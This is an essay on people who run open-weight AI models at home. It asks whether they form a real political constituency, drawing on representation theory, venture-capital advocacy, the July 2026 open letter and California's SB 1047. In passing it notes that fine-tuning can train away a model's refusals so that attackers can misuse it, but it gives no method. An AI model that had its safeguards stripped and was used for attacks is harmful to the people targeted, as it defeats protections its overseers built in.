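# The Home AI Tinkerer as a Political Argument and as a Real Constituency

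## Running AI models at home, and what makes a group a constituency

Home users of AI run or modify AI models on hardware they own, such as a laptop or gaming PC, mainly for their own purposes. They use models that companies have published for anyone to download. In politics, they appear mostly in other people's arguments. Companies and investors who oppose legal limits on published models often argue on behalf of the individual who experiments with AI on a home computer. This "home tinkerer" may or may not resemble the people who actually run models at home. Judging the resemblance takes some knowledge of what running a model at home involves and a little political theory about speaking for others.

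### From published weights to a working model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for computing with them. The developer sets the weights by training the model on huge amounts of text. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's guesses at the next word. Developers often put the number of weights in a model's name, so a "7B" model has about seven billion.

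A company that keeps its weights private sells access to the model, so users send text to the company's servers and get text back. A company that releases open weights lets people download them, most often from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. The training data and code may stay private, which is why some people object to calling such models "open source". *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) found that members of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models at home, were split over the label, with the more practical ones content to have the weights. A company can switch off a service it hosts, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

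The downloaded file is often too big for a home computer, so people usually shrink it with quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Weights commonly come as 16-bit numbers, so a 7B model takes about 14 gigabytes. Four bits allow only sixteen different values, far too few for a whole model, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. If a block's scale is 0.1, the software stores a weight of 0.33 as the whole number 3 and later multiplies it by 0.1 to get 0.30, an error of 0.03. Across billions of weights, such errors make the answers somewhat worse, but the 7B model now fits in about 4 gigabytes.

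To run the model, a program loads the weights into memory and splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It then computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model. The user collects perhaps a few hundred or many thousands of examples of the behaviour they want and continues training the model on them. Adjusting every weight takes several times as much memory as running the model, so people at home tend to use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, the method might train two smaller grids, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096. Multiplied together, these produce a full-sized correction, but they hold only 65,536 numbers,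 one for every 256 in the original. With a correction of that size, a hobbyist can give a model a new tone or teach it a file format. They can also train away its refusals, which is one reason some people want limits on open weights.

A derivative model is one made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing someone else's published weights. Home users need not make their own. Hugging Face (2026) describes individuals and small collectives who quantize, adapt and redistribute models, and so influence what typical users can run. For many people, "running AI at home" therefore means downloading a model that another enthusiast has already compressed.

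### From LLaMA to the tools of 2026

Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models from 7B to 65B, on February 24, 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved, but within about a week somebody had leaked them through a file-sharing network. Meta reported that the 13B version beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks. The programmer Simon Willison copied that claim into his notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*. A good laptop could now run a model of roughly GPT-3's class, if someone could write the software.

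Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released *llama.cpp* on March 10, 2023. Its original description said the main goal was to run the LLaMA model on a MacBook with 4-bit quantization, and that Gerganov had hacked it together in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly. It did work, and a day later Willison (2023), in *11th March 2023*, reported running the 7B model on a MacBook Pro, where it took up 4 gigabytes after quantization.

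Later developments mostly made running models at home more practical. Early updates to the software kept breaking older model files, so users backed a standard file format, GGUF. One user created KoboldCpp, a variant of llama.cpp intended to be more stable, and another built PocketPal, which runs models on a phone. Lee and colleagues trace all three developments on r/LocalLLaMA. Desktop programs such as Ollama and LM Studio greatly reduced the need to type commands. The models improved too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which came close to the best private models of the time, though the full version was far too large for an ordinary home computer.

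By April 2026 Willison (2026) was running a model from Alibaba's Qwen family under llama.cpp at about 25 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. He also reported on his weblog that ggml.ai, Gerganov's company, had joined Hugging Face, so llama.cpp, which began as an evening project, now has corporate backing.

### Four people in one picture

The "home tinkerer" in political speeches can refer to at least four kinds of people. The first is the hobbyist, who runs models out of curiosity, to write horror stories, or to keep private notes off other people's servers, and has no obligation to deliver a working product to anyone.

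Some professional developers also work at home, possibly on the same graphics card as a hobbyist, but for paying clients. According to Lee and colleagues, some members of r/LocalLLaMA sell fine-tuned systems or install models for businesses. The same people may well be hobbyists in their spare time. A startup founder can also begin at home, but means to serve customers, usually with investors' money, and depends on open weights to build a product. Hugging Face notes, for instance, that Thinking Machines built the model options of its product Tinker entirely on open weights.

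Companies that run open-weight models on their own servers are not home users. More than 30 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on Hugging Face. An account shows interest more than use, but these companies have lawyers and purchasing departments, unlike someone tinkering at home.

A law can affect one of these four groups without affecting the others. A duty on anyone who sells an AI service would apply to the founder and perhaps to a professional who freelances, but not to the hobbyist. A ban on publishing model weights would affect all four in different ways. For example, the hobbyist would lose a pastime, while the company would lose a supplier. The term "home users" covers the hobbyist, and covers the professional only while they work mainly for their own purposes. Founders and companies may also deserve a hearing, but evidence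 about them should not be counted as evidence about home users.

### Acting for people and portraying them

What would it take to represent home users, when nobody has been elected to do it? The standard starting point is the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who defined representing by the representative's conduct, as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". Earlier writers had defined it by authorisation (the represented gave someone the power to act), accountability (they can call that person to account afterwards), likeness or symbols.

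Pitkin argues that a representative may use better judgment than the person they represent, rather than simply obey. She imagines going to a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with figures. Jones would give up on the numbers and decide badly, and a representative who did the same would be no use to him. But Jones must be able to say what he wants, and when he does, the representative should follow his wishes or have a good reason, based on Jones's own interest, for not doing so. Representing a whole population this way requires institutions through which people can express their wishes and get an answer.

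Under an older idea of representation, a group can be represented by people it did not elect. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, reconstructs this idea from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British politician. Birmingham elected no members to Parliament, but Bristol did, and both cities lived by trade. Bristol's members stood for the trading interest, so on Burke's view they gave Birmingham "virtual" representation. This is probably the best case for a technology firm that speaks for home users without asking them, since both have a stake in open weights and a firm that defends its own stake also defends theirs. The argument depends on Burke's assumption, which Pitkin draws out, that interests are few, broad and fixed, and that each place has just one. If Birmingham had wanted something that Bristol did not, nobody in Parliament would have had a reason to argue for it.

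Michael Saward, another political theorist, thought Pitkin had taken the represented too much for granted. Constituents' interests aren't self-evident, so anyone who speaks for them has to describe them first. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, therefore treats representation as a claim that people make and others accept or reject, in or out of elections. A claim has five parts: a maker puts forward a subject, which stands for an object, which relates to a referent, and offers the claim to an audience. For example, an investment firm (maker) might put itself forward (subject) as the defender of the home AI tinkerer (object), a picture of actual home users (referent), before a legislature (audience).

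Saward (2006), in *Representation*, distinguishes the object of a political claim, which is an idea of a real thing, from the referent, which is the thing itself. Any such idea leaves things out, as when a member of parliament praises "hard-working families", so selection alone does not prove bad faith. Saward also warns against holding political claims to a strict standard of truth. That warning seems right for a word like "hard-working", but it has less force where the claim implies something that can be counted or checked, such as how many people run models at home or whether a bill would apply to them.

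People can also answer back, which Saward calls "reading back". He gives the constituent's retort as "who are you to tell me what I want?" But in one of his examples, a speaker presents the singer Bono to Western politicians as a symbol of what indebted countries need, and the people of those countries may never hear the claim, let alone dispute it. Claims about home users can easily take this form, since the listener who matters is a legislator. Such a claim can silence people by speaking in their place, but it can also give them a name under which to object. In an essay for general readers, Saward suggests asking what the people concerned think of the claim and whether they have a chance to make counter-claims.

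Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* shows that Pitkin and Saward are partly talking about different things. Acting for someone involves two parties, as when a lobbyist represents home users. Portraying someone adds a third term, the description, as when the lobbyist represents home users *as* lone inventors. A lobbyist can do one well and the other badly. One with a silly picture of home users may still defeat a bill that would have hurt them, while another who portrays them accurately and affectionately may campaign for something they have no use for.

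### Why large groups seldom organise

Home users who dislike how others speak for them could form an association and speak for themselves, but this is hard to do. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it as a person would, even if every member is rational and they all agree on the goal. People had previously assumed that it would.

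The reason is that a self-interested member will pay for a political campaign alone only if their share of the group's gain is greater than the campaign's cost. In a hypothetical case, a bill would cost a million home users $50 each, or $50 million in all, and a campaign to stop it would cost $1 million. The group would gain far more than it spent, but no single user will spend $1 million to save $50. Splitting the cost doesn't solve the problem, because one person's contribution will almost certainly not decide the outcome, and if the bill fails, those who paid nothing benefit just as much.

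A company that would lose $5 million under the same bill could pay for the whole campaign and come out ahead. Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member has this kind of stake, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether any one member helps. Groups in between are small enough for members to notice each other and bargain. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed are the usual examples of latent groups in *collective action* (Olson 2008), and a few large firms in one industry are the standard contrast.

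Olson drew an odd conclusion from this, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The party with the most at stake pays, and the others benefit without paying. On this account, home users may be benefiting from lobbying that a company pays for, and their silence need not mean that they object or don't care. But the company also decides what to lobby for. It will stop when its own interest is satisfied, and it has no reason to spend money on a question that matters only to home users.

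Large groups do sometimes organise, but they need what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether each individual contributes. Unions have made membership a condition of the job. American farm organisations took dues out of the rebates that farmers got from cooperatives, and medical associations offer journals and insurance. People join for benefits such as insurance, and the association's power to lobby is a by-product.

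Home users fit this theory awkwardly because they often give away their work. Gerganov published llama.cpp for everyone. When one forum member lacked the computing power to train larger versions of a model, others donated theirs, as Lee and colleagues recount. A strict reader of Olson might have predicted much less of this. The kind of good probably explains the difference. Someone who writes a program to run a model on their own laptop gets the full benefit immediately, even if nobody else ever uses it, and sharing it takes almost no effort. Lobbying offers no such private benefit. It is slow and often fails, and an unfinished campaign is of no use to the person who ran it. A lively software community is therefore weak evidence of a political organisation, though it could become the base for one, as farm cooperatives did.

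### Three tests for a constituency

For these arguments, a constituency is a group with shared interests that can organise, press those interests on officials and hold its spokesmen to account. Three tests for such a group follow from the work of Pitkin, Saward and Olson.

To be a constituency, the members of a group need to share an interest with one another and with whoever speaks for them. Burke's argument about Birmingham depends on this. The evidence for a shared interest among home users is what they say they want, what a given law would require of them, and whether the firms that invoke them want the same things. Agreement on one bill does not mean they will agree on the next.

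A group is organised if it has members, money and somebody whose job is to answer when a legislature asks for comments. A busy forum alone doesn't meet this standard. Failing the test doesn't show that people are indifferent, since Olson's argument predicts that a large group will stay silent even if its members care a good deal.

*Can they dismiss or correct those who speak for them?* Dismissal is the stronger power. Members of an association can vote out its board or stop paying dues, but home users cannot remove the partners of an investment firm, who answer to their investors. Correction requires less. Home users must learn of the claim, and their objection must reach the officials who heard it. A complaint on a forum that no legislator reads would count as reading back in Saward's sense, but it would not change what legislators believe about home users.

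## Letters, essays and speeches: how advocates use the lone developer

Advocates of open weights mention the home tinkerer less often than one might expect. The word "hobbyist" does not appear in Andreessen Horowitz's Little Tech agenda, in its letter against California's SB 1047, or in the open letter of July 2026 that more than 270 organisations signed. Advocates come closest when they mention a student, a garage or a graphics card that the government might seize. They give each a line or two, then usually turn to startups or a large company.

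An individual can matter to an argument that barely mentions them, for instance when a writer warns that a law would affect "anyone". So it helps to ask whom the writers of each text name as the beneficiary, what they want from government, and who would gain most if they got it.

### A student and some "rogue GPUs"

Marc Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an attack on people who wanted to restrict AI. The literary critic Alan Jacobs wrote critical notes on it soon afterwards.

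Andreessen ends with a plan. First, he wants big AI companies to build as fast and aggressively as they can, provided they don't persuade the government to shield them from competition. Second, he wants startups to have the same freedom, without protection or subsidy. Third, he wants open source to face "no regulatory barriers", because he argues that open models help students all over the world learn how to build and use AI, even when those models don't beat the companies' products.

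This student is probably the closest thing to a home user in any of the firm's texts. Andreessen allows that open models may be worse than commercial ones, and a student who wants to learn how a model works can do so on a small one. This example therefore supports having some good open models, a more modest demand than removing every barrier to all of them.

Andreessen mentions the graphics card earlier, where he argues that nobody could ban AI because it is only "math and code". Stopping it, he writes, would take a world government that watched every computer, with "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters seizing rogue GPUs" (the chips on graphics cards, which also run AI models). He doesn't describe the owner, but it is easy to picture somebody at home. The argument has some force against a ban on AI as such, which would have to be enforced in people's houses. It has much less force against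 a rule on what companies may publish, because officials could apply that to the few firms able to train a large model and leave everybody's graphics card alone.

Andreessen is open about his own stake. He describes the engineers who build AI as heroes and says his firm is thrilled to back as many of them as it can. Jacobs objects that Andreessen questions the motives of AI's critics, and describes some of them as paid, but never questions his own motives, even though he gets richer the more AI succeeds. That complaint about consistency is fair, but it doesn't weaken the argument about the student, who may benefit from open models even if an investor benefits far more.

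### Little Tech and its garage

A year later the firm named its political cause Little Tech, which *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) defines as tech startups, in contrast to the big established companies. Hobbyists fall outside that definition because they have no company. The garage appears as part of a history running from Edison and Ford to SpaceX and Tesla, in which "the path to greatness starts in a garage". Every name on that list stands for a large industrial enterprise. The garage is treated as the place where a great company begins, and by this standard someone who stays there happily running a model for their own amusement has made no progress.

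The policies the two founders want fit the definition. They oppose a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which they say would kill startups and the venture capital industry that funds them. They also want more skilled immigration, more nuclear power and better access for startups to defence contracts, but they do not mention open-source AI.

Hardly any of this would affect a home user. The complaint that regulators block large companies from buying startups mainly concerns investors, who often get their money back through such sales. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda Is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* goes further and argues that the agenda defends a16z's investments against consumer protection. Motives are hard to prove, but the firm shows its own interest when it names venture capital among the industries at risk.

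Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote as a publisher of model weights rather than an investor in their users. He released *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on July 23, 2024, together with Llama 3.1, a family of models with up to 405 billion weights. Zuckerberg says developers, chief executives and officials tell him they want to adapt models to their own needs, keep control of their data, avoid dependence on one supplier and pay less. He warns that if all leading models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have them, while startups, universities and small businesses would miss out.

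"Developers" could include people working at home, but the needs he describes are mostly those of organisations with confidential data and large bills. He asks for little specific legislation and mainly wants governments to see open source as in their interest. He is open about why the release benefits Meta. The company doesn't want to depend on a competitor's closed platform, as it has depended on Apple's, and it can give models away because it doesn't rely on selling access to them for revenue. Home users also benefited from the release, which included a version with 8 billion weights that many of them could run.

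### SB 1047 and "anyone" who modifies a model

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on safety duties for developers of very large models, made the individual who modifies a model part of the argument. Anjney Midha, then a partner at a16z, put the firm's case in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview on its own podcast. He spoke for startups, founders, academics and open-source researchers, and said legislators should consult their constituents, who in this case included startup founders.

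Twice in the interview, the conversation turns to ordinary people and then moves away from them. The interviewer asks what "everyday people" can do about the bill, then immediately gives examples: a founder, an engineer, somebody who is just concerned. Earlier, the interviewer raises open-source projects that run on "skeletal budgets". Midha answers with good examples of openness, but from companies without skeletal budgets: Google, which published the design behind today's language models; OpenAI, which built on it; and Mistral and Facebook, whose released weights help other startups.

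In August, a16z (2024) made its legal argument in a fourteen-page letter to Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill. Wiener had said that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The firm's chief legal officer replied that it would reach "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way". Read literally, that includes a hobbyist fine-tuning such a model in the evening. But the next sentence is about startups, particularly those that rely on open-source models, and the letter never mentions hobbyists.

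The literal reading is also doubtful. The same letter quotes a passage of the bill under which a fine-tuned model became a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, far more than a home computer could perform in its owner's lifetime. The firm pointed to a wider category, "covered model derivatives", which had no such threshold. But a bill can define a category without imposing duties on everyone in it, and in this passage the firm names no duty for a person who modified a model.

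The startups in the letter are not all small either. To show that even young companies would cross the $100 million line, a16z says that many AI startups have raised well over that amount, but raising $100 million in total is different from spending it on training one model. The firm also argues that even well-funded startups have little money left for lawyers, citing an article about OpenAI, which might have lost $5 billion that year.

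A more serious argument is that computing gets cheaper, so a threshold that catches only the largest companies today may catch small developers later. The firm notes that at least three existing models had passed 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none sixteen months earlier, and that the computing used in training was growing about fourfold a year. It also cites the American export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now cover a smartphone.

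The figures show growth but don't establish that the bill already covered those three models. The threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations applied to fine-tuning. The threshold for a model trained from scratch was 10^26, and the largest version of Llama 3.1, one of the three, had used only about 3.8 × 10^25.

The comparison with export controls has a different problem, which is clearer in Midha's interview. His interviewer claims that the Macintosh G4, an Apple computer from the 1990s, would have been a national security threat by the bill's parameters. But export controls measured how fast a machine could calculate, while SB 1047 counted the total operations used to train a model. At roughly a billion operations a second, a G4 would have needed about three billion years to reach 10^26 operations.

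Midha also expects better algorithms to let smaller training runs match today's largest, and concludes that the threshold would soon cover many more models. But a model trained with fewer operations is less likely to reach the threshold. Cheaper computing would push more models above 10^26 operations, but the bill also has a cost test, and a model that becomes cheaper to train may fall below $100 million. Midha replies that nobody knows which costs to count, such as salaries, earlier training runs or the price of the base model. That is a reasonable criticism of the drafting, but uncertainty about which costs count doesn't show that the bill would cover many more models.

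### The little guy and Microsoft

The clearest example of advocates shifting from the individual to a large firm is a joint statement that the founders of a16z published in November 2024 with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. Horowitz, Smith and colleagues (2024) write in *AI for Startups* that both firms know something about "the little guy working to achieve greatness from their garage". The next sentence identifies this person with the story of Microsoft and the mission of a16z. Three paragraphs later, Microsoft promises investments in computing that it says "only a Big Tech company" of its size can afford.

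Microsoft did begin small, so the argument isn't dishonest. But it works only if the little guy is a future company. A reader who starts out wanting to protect a person in a garage ends up with a reason to listen to Microsoft, because Microsoft also started small.

The two firms want regulation only where the benefits exceed the costs, protection for open source, public collections of data, and a "right to learn", by which they mean that copyright should not stop machines from learning from published works. A home user who fine-tunes a model on novels might welcome this right, but it would save far more money for a company that trains on a large part of everything ever published. The firms also ask for public money for digital literacy, which is the request most plainly meant for ordinary people.

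a16z has used its own co-founder as the lone builder in its copyright arguments. *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* credits open web standards with giving "a young Marc Andreessen" his chance. Again, readers already know that the builder succeeded, since Andreessen went on to co-found Netscape and a16z itself.

Over the following year, a16z settled on the slogan that governments should regulate the use of AI, not its development. Perault (2025) compares AI to a hammer in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*: the law punishes a person who hurts somebody with a hammer but has no special regime for manufacturing them. Midha had made the same argument more bluntly, asking for "zero liability at the model layer" and laws aimed at malicious users.

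Developers would gain most from this principle, including the nearly 100 AI firms that a16z told Wiener its funds had invested in. A hobbyist who publishes a derivative model is also a developer and would share the protection, but has much less to protect. The principle is less attractive for people who only run models at home, because if the maker of the hammer is never responsible, the person holding it is. Law-abiding hobbyists may not mind, but it is not obvious that home users would choose this division of responsibility if asked.

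Perault names startups and consumers as the people he wants to help. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) introduces a16z's policy with the question "Who's speaking up for startups in Washington, D.C.?" This is openly a representative claim in Saward's sense, made on behalf of founders. It would be unfair to accuse a16z of constantly posing as the spokesman of hobbyists. It usually makes the narrower claim to speak for startups, and references to the individual developer mostly make that claim more sympathetic.

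### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). On July 24 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, used his first post on X to share an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026).

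The signatories come closest to mentioning a person at home when they define open-weight models as ones that "anyone can download". They list startups, established businesses, universities and public institutions as those who gain access, and they want AI to reach factories, hospitals, farms, classrooms and main-street businesses. They promise "customers" more control, but by this they mean organisations that want to keep their data, avoid dependence on one provider and run models wherever their business requires. Individuals appear mainly in the opening lines, as the open-source pioneers of the 1980s whose work now supports the internet, the largest technology companies and the American military.

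The signatories ask the government to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared data and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and want lawmakers to distinguish it from unlawful copying. Home users clearly have an interest in avoiding restrictions, but the computing subsidy would go to startups and researchers. Distillation matters to home users indirectly, because it can improve small models, the kind most of them can run.

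Forlini doubts that the firms signed on principle and describes what some of them stand to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and may need the customers who run those models more as OpenAI and Anthropic design their own chips. Replit builds its service on other companies' models, and open models give it cheaper and more adaptable ones. OpenAI may want the government to stay out of decisions about which models a company can offer. These are Forlini's inferences, though Replit's head of AI, Michele Catasta, told her that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices.

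The letter first appeared with 25 signatories, all of them companies or other organisations. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted the same day that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. OpenAI had joined by the next day, when Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories. Google had signed by July 26, when a Chinese news report, IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入* (2026), put the total at 50. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave a total of 235 on August 2. On August 3 the copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 names, including Amazon's but still not Anthropic's.

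Signing the letter doesn't commit a firm to publish any weights, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and still keep their best models closed. A signature shows only that a firm opposes restrictions on open models.

Some of the later signatories, including the makers of Ollama and LM Studio and a network of meetups called AI Tinkerers, are much closer to home users than Nvidia or Microsoft are. Their signatures are the best evidence that the letter had support among people who know home users well. But the toolmakers signed as companies, and their users did not vote on the decision. The letter also did not add home users to its list of those who gain access, which is the same in the version with 270 names as in the version with 25.

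Individuals did sign another letter that week, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Willison mentions. In the letter, published on July 28, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support work on ways to slow automated AI development. Their employers and job titles gave their names some weight that a person running models at home doesn't have.

### One rule for everybody

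Advocates have a good answer to the complaint that they leave home users out. Almost every home user depends on a model that some company paid to train. If the law makes that company liable for what strangers do with its weights, it may stop publishing them, and then startups, universities and hobbyists all lose access, regardless of which ones the law or the lobbyists mention.

Midha relies on this reasoning when he compares SB 1047 to holding carmakers liable for accidents in cars that drivers have modified. The argument holds only if companies respond by withholding their models, and a16z's letter to Wiener offers some evidence that they do. Apple and Meta had recently announced that they would withhold AI models from the European Union because of its regulations. Such announcements are partly a bargaining tactic, but users in Europe still went without the models.

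This is the commercial form of the argument about Bristol and Birmingham. It seems sound to me against a general ban on open weights, because firms and home users would lose the same thing and the firms have the money to object. It gets weaker as the rule gets narrower. A limit on releasing only frontier-scale models could hurt cloud companies and some startups badly but barely affect a hobbyist with a laptop, at least until the effects reached smaller models. A subsidy for startups' computing does nothing for that hobbyist. Advocates tend to claim that "one rule affects everybody" about regulation in general, but the claim needs to be checked against each rule.

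The defence also explains why advocates so rarely mention the tinkerer. If everyone downstream has the same interest, an advocate can choose whichever beneficiary the audience likes best, and legislators like jobs and national security. In *Ben Horowitz: The Fight Over Open Source AI*, a podcast episode that a16z released two days after the July letter, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) rest the case on security, innovation and competition, which can all be argued without mentioning a person at home.

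### The attacker and the dissident

Supporters of limits also invoke a lone figure, one who downloads a model, trains away its refusals and uses it to break into a hospital's network or make a pathogen. Much like the home tinkerer, this person works in private, on their own hardware, with a modified model that nobody else can inspect or switch off.

In his reply to the July letter, which Willison quotes, Anthropic head Dario Amodei warns about models "misused to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks". His words cover criminal gangs and governments as well as individuals. He is not asking for a ban. According to Forlini, he considers one protectionist and ineffective, and prefers stronger safety testing for all models, open and closed, along with limits on chip exports and on distillation by Chinese companies.

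The number of tinkerers matters to the argument in a way that the number of attackers doesn't. If one of ten million home users caused a catastrophe, the harmless pleasure of the rest would count for something, but it wouldn't undo the damage. Counting home users therefore can't settle the dispute. That would require knowing how much an open model adds to an attacker's abilities, beyond what is available anyway, and how much it adds to the defence. The July signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', but they offer no measurements of which side gains more from broad access. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more.

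The advocates' view of people who might misuse AI has shifted a little. Andreessen agreed in 2023 that AI would make it easier for criminals and terrorists to do bad things, but he thought existing laws already covered nearly all of those things. Midha granted in 2024 that models might make attacks faster and larger, but he called the models neutral and the methods of attack the same as before. By 2026 a16z had signed a letter conceding that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall them and modified versions are hard to trace. The firm still opposes a ban.

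The dissident is a more appealing figure. Gladstein (2026) opens *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a November essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, by asking the reader to imagine "a dissident at her laptop" in Iran, India or Thailand, late at night, with a protest to plan by morning. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, a government may demand her queries from the company, or a spy may steal them. If she runs a model on her own machine, her queries stay there, and she doesn't need a credit card from a bank that an American company trusts.

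Hobbyists often want privacy as a matter of preference, but a dissident could go to prison without it. The dissident in these arguments also represents real people. Alex Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which he says has helped dozens of activists use AI assistants in the past year, including Srdja Popovic of Serbia and Leopoldo López of Venezuela. He, at least, has met the people he writes about, and they can correct him if he misrepresents them.

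The technology is not yet as capable as the scene suggests. Further on, Gladstein calls local AI "the holy grail" but concedes that it is still in its early stages, and that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. A local model also protects her only from requests to a company for her data and from people who intercept her queries, not from police who take the laptop.

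Even here, Gladstein turns from the woman at her laptop to a large firm by the fifth paragraph. He describes Jensen Huang as the loudest champion of open weights and credits him with leading Nvidia to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia, which makes many of the chips that run her model, would then also own the library she downloads it from. Gladstein may be right that she needs a powerful ally. But if the company's interests changed, a dissident in Iran would have even less say than a hobbyist in Ohio, who can at least write to a member of Congress.

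## Bills and statutes: which duties would reach a home user

Most AI safety laws use the amount of computing that went into a model as their first test, so simple arithmetic largely shows whether they apply to somebody at home. A hobbyist might fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of eighty novels. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to compute the model's guess and four to calculate how to change the weights. The total is about 6 × 8 billion × 10 million, or 4.8 × 10^17 operations. A gaming card that performs 5 × 10^13 useful operations a second would finish in under three hours. Low-rank adaptation would need roughly a third fewer operations, because it doesn't calculate changes to the original weights.

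### SB 1047 as the legislature passed it

The California Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

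The fine-tuning threshold is about 60 million times the size of the hobbyist's job, and the gaming card would need some 19,000 years to reach it. *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a summer 2024 article in Understanding AI, put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million. At that rate, the hobbyist's computing would cost about 50 cents.

The fine-tuning rule also applied only if the original model was covered, and no model of this size was close to being covered. Meta trained the 8B version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations by the same formula, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

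The bill placed its safety duties on the "developer", meaning a person who did the original training of a covered model or whose fine-tuning passed both thresholds. That made a16z's warning about "anyone" who modified a covered model too broad, although the bill did count even an unmodified copy as a derivative. A hobbyist who downloaded and quantized a covered model would have had a derivative on their computer but none of these duties. An individual could in principle have been a developer, but only by spending more than $10 million on a single round of fine-tuning.

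Two other duties would not have reached home users, although they sounded as if they might. Developers would have had to be able to shut down the copies of their models that they controlled, but not copies on other people's computers. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, which would not have included someone renting a graphics card for a weekend.

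The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who defended the bill, wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that, apart from some whistleblower protections, the law did not apply to readers who stayed below the spending thresholds and didn't rent out a very large cluster. He was right about the duties the bill imposed directly.

### How the drafts changed

Critics of SB 1047 sometimes described an outdated version of the bill. An early draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, centred on "hazardous capability", meaning a model's ability to make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as a mass-casualty weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks. The draft counted abilities that appeared only after fine-tuning.

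The version that the Senate passed in May 2024, by 32 votes to 1, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Understanding AI, it also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. This second test could have come much closer to home users, because developers can get the same performance from smaller models as methods improve. Some of the models that people run on good home computers in 2026 may well match one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The hobbyist would still not have trained the model, but its publisher might have had to comply with the whole bill.

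Jeremy Howard, who runs the research lab Answer.AI and teaches a popular free course on AI programming, opposed an early draft of the bill in a personal submission, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. He objected that the definition of a covered model was so broad that it could include many open models posing little risk. This was a reasonable complaint about the draft's performance test, but it is a weak one against the final text, because no open-weight model of the time would have met the final definition.

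In the Assembly, Wiener removed the performance test and added the $100 million minimum. State officials could later change the number of operations, but the dollar amount could change only with inflation. Understanding AI wrote that this might make the bill ineffective, since companies were learning to train better models for less money.

The rule on fine-tuning also changed. A California Assembly committee analysed a version that already had the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations but no minimum cost. The final version added a minimum cost of $10 million, which largely answers a16z's argument that cheaper computing would bring small developers under the law. At 2024 prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $30 million, so if prices fell by more than two thirds, somebody could do that much fine-tuning without counting as a developer under the bill.

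One change made the bill stricter. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noticed that the July draft restricted commercial and public use of a dangerous model but did not mention private use. The final text also restricted a developer's own use, except for training, testing and legal compliance. Private use by anyone else remained unrestricted.

Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, whose writer had opposed the bill from the start, describes the last round of changes, many of which came from a letter by Anthropic. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American law, and replaced a planned new agency with a Board of Frontier Models. One of the board's nine members was to come from "the open-source community". This was the closest any of these laws came to giving home users a representative, although the governor would have chosen the member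 and the community could not have removed them.

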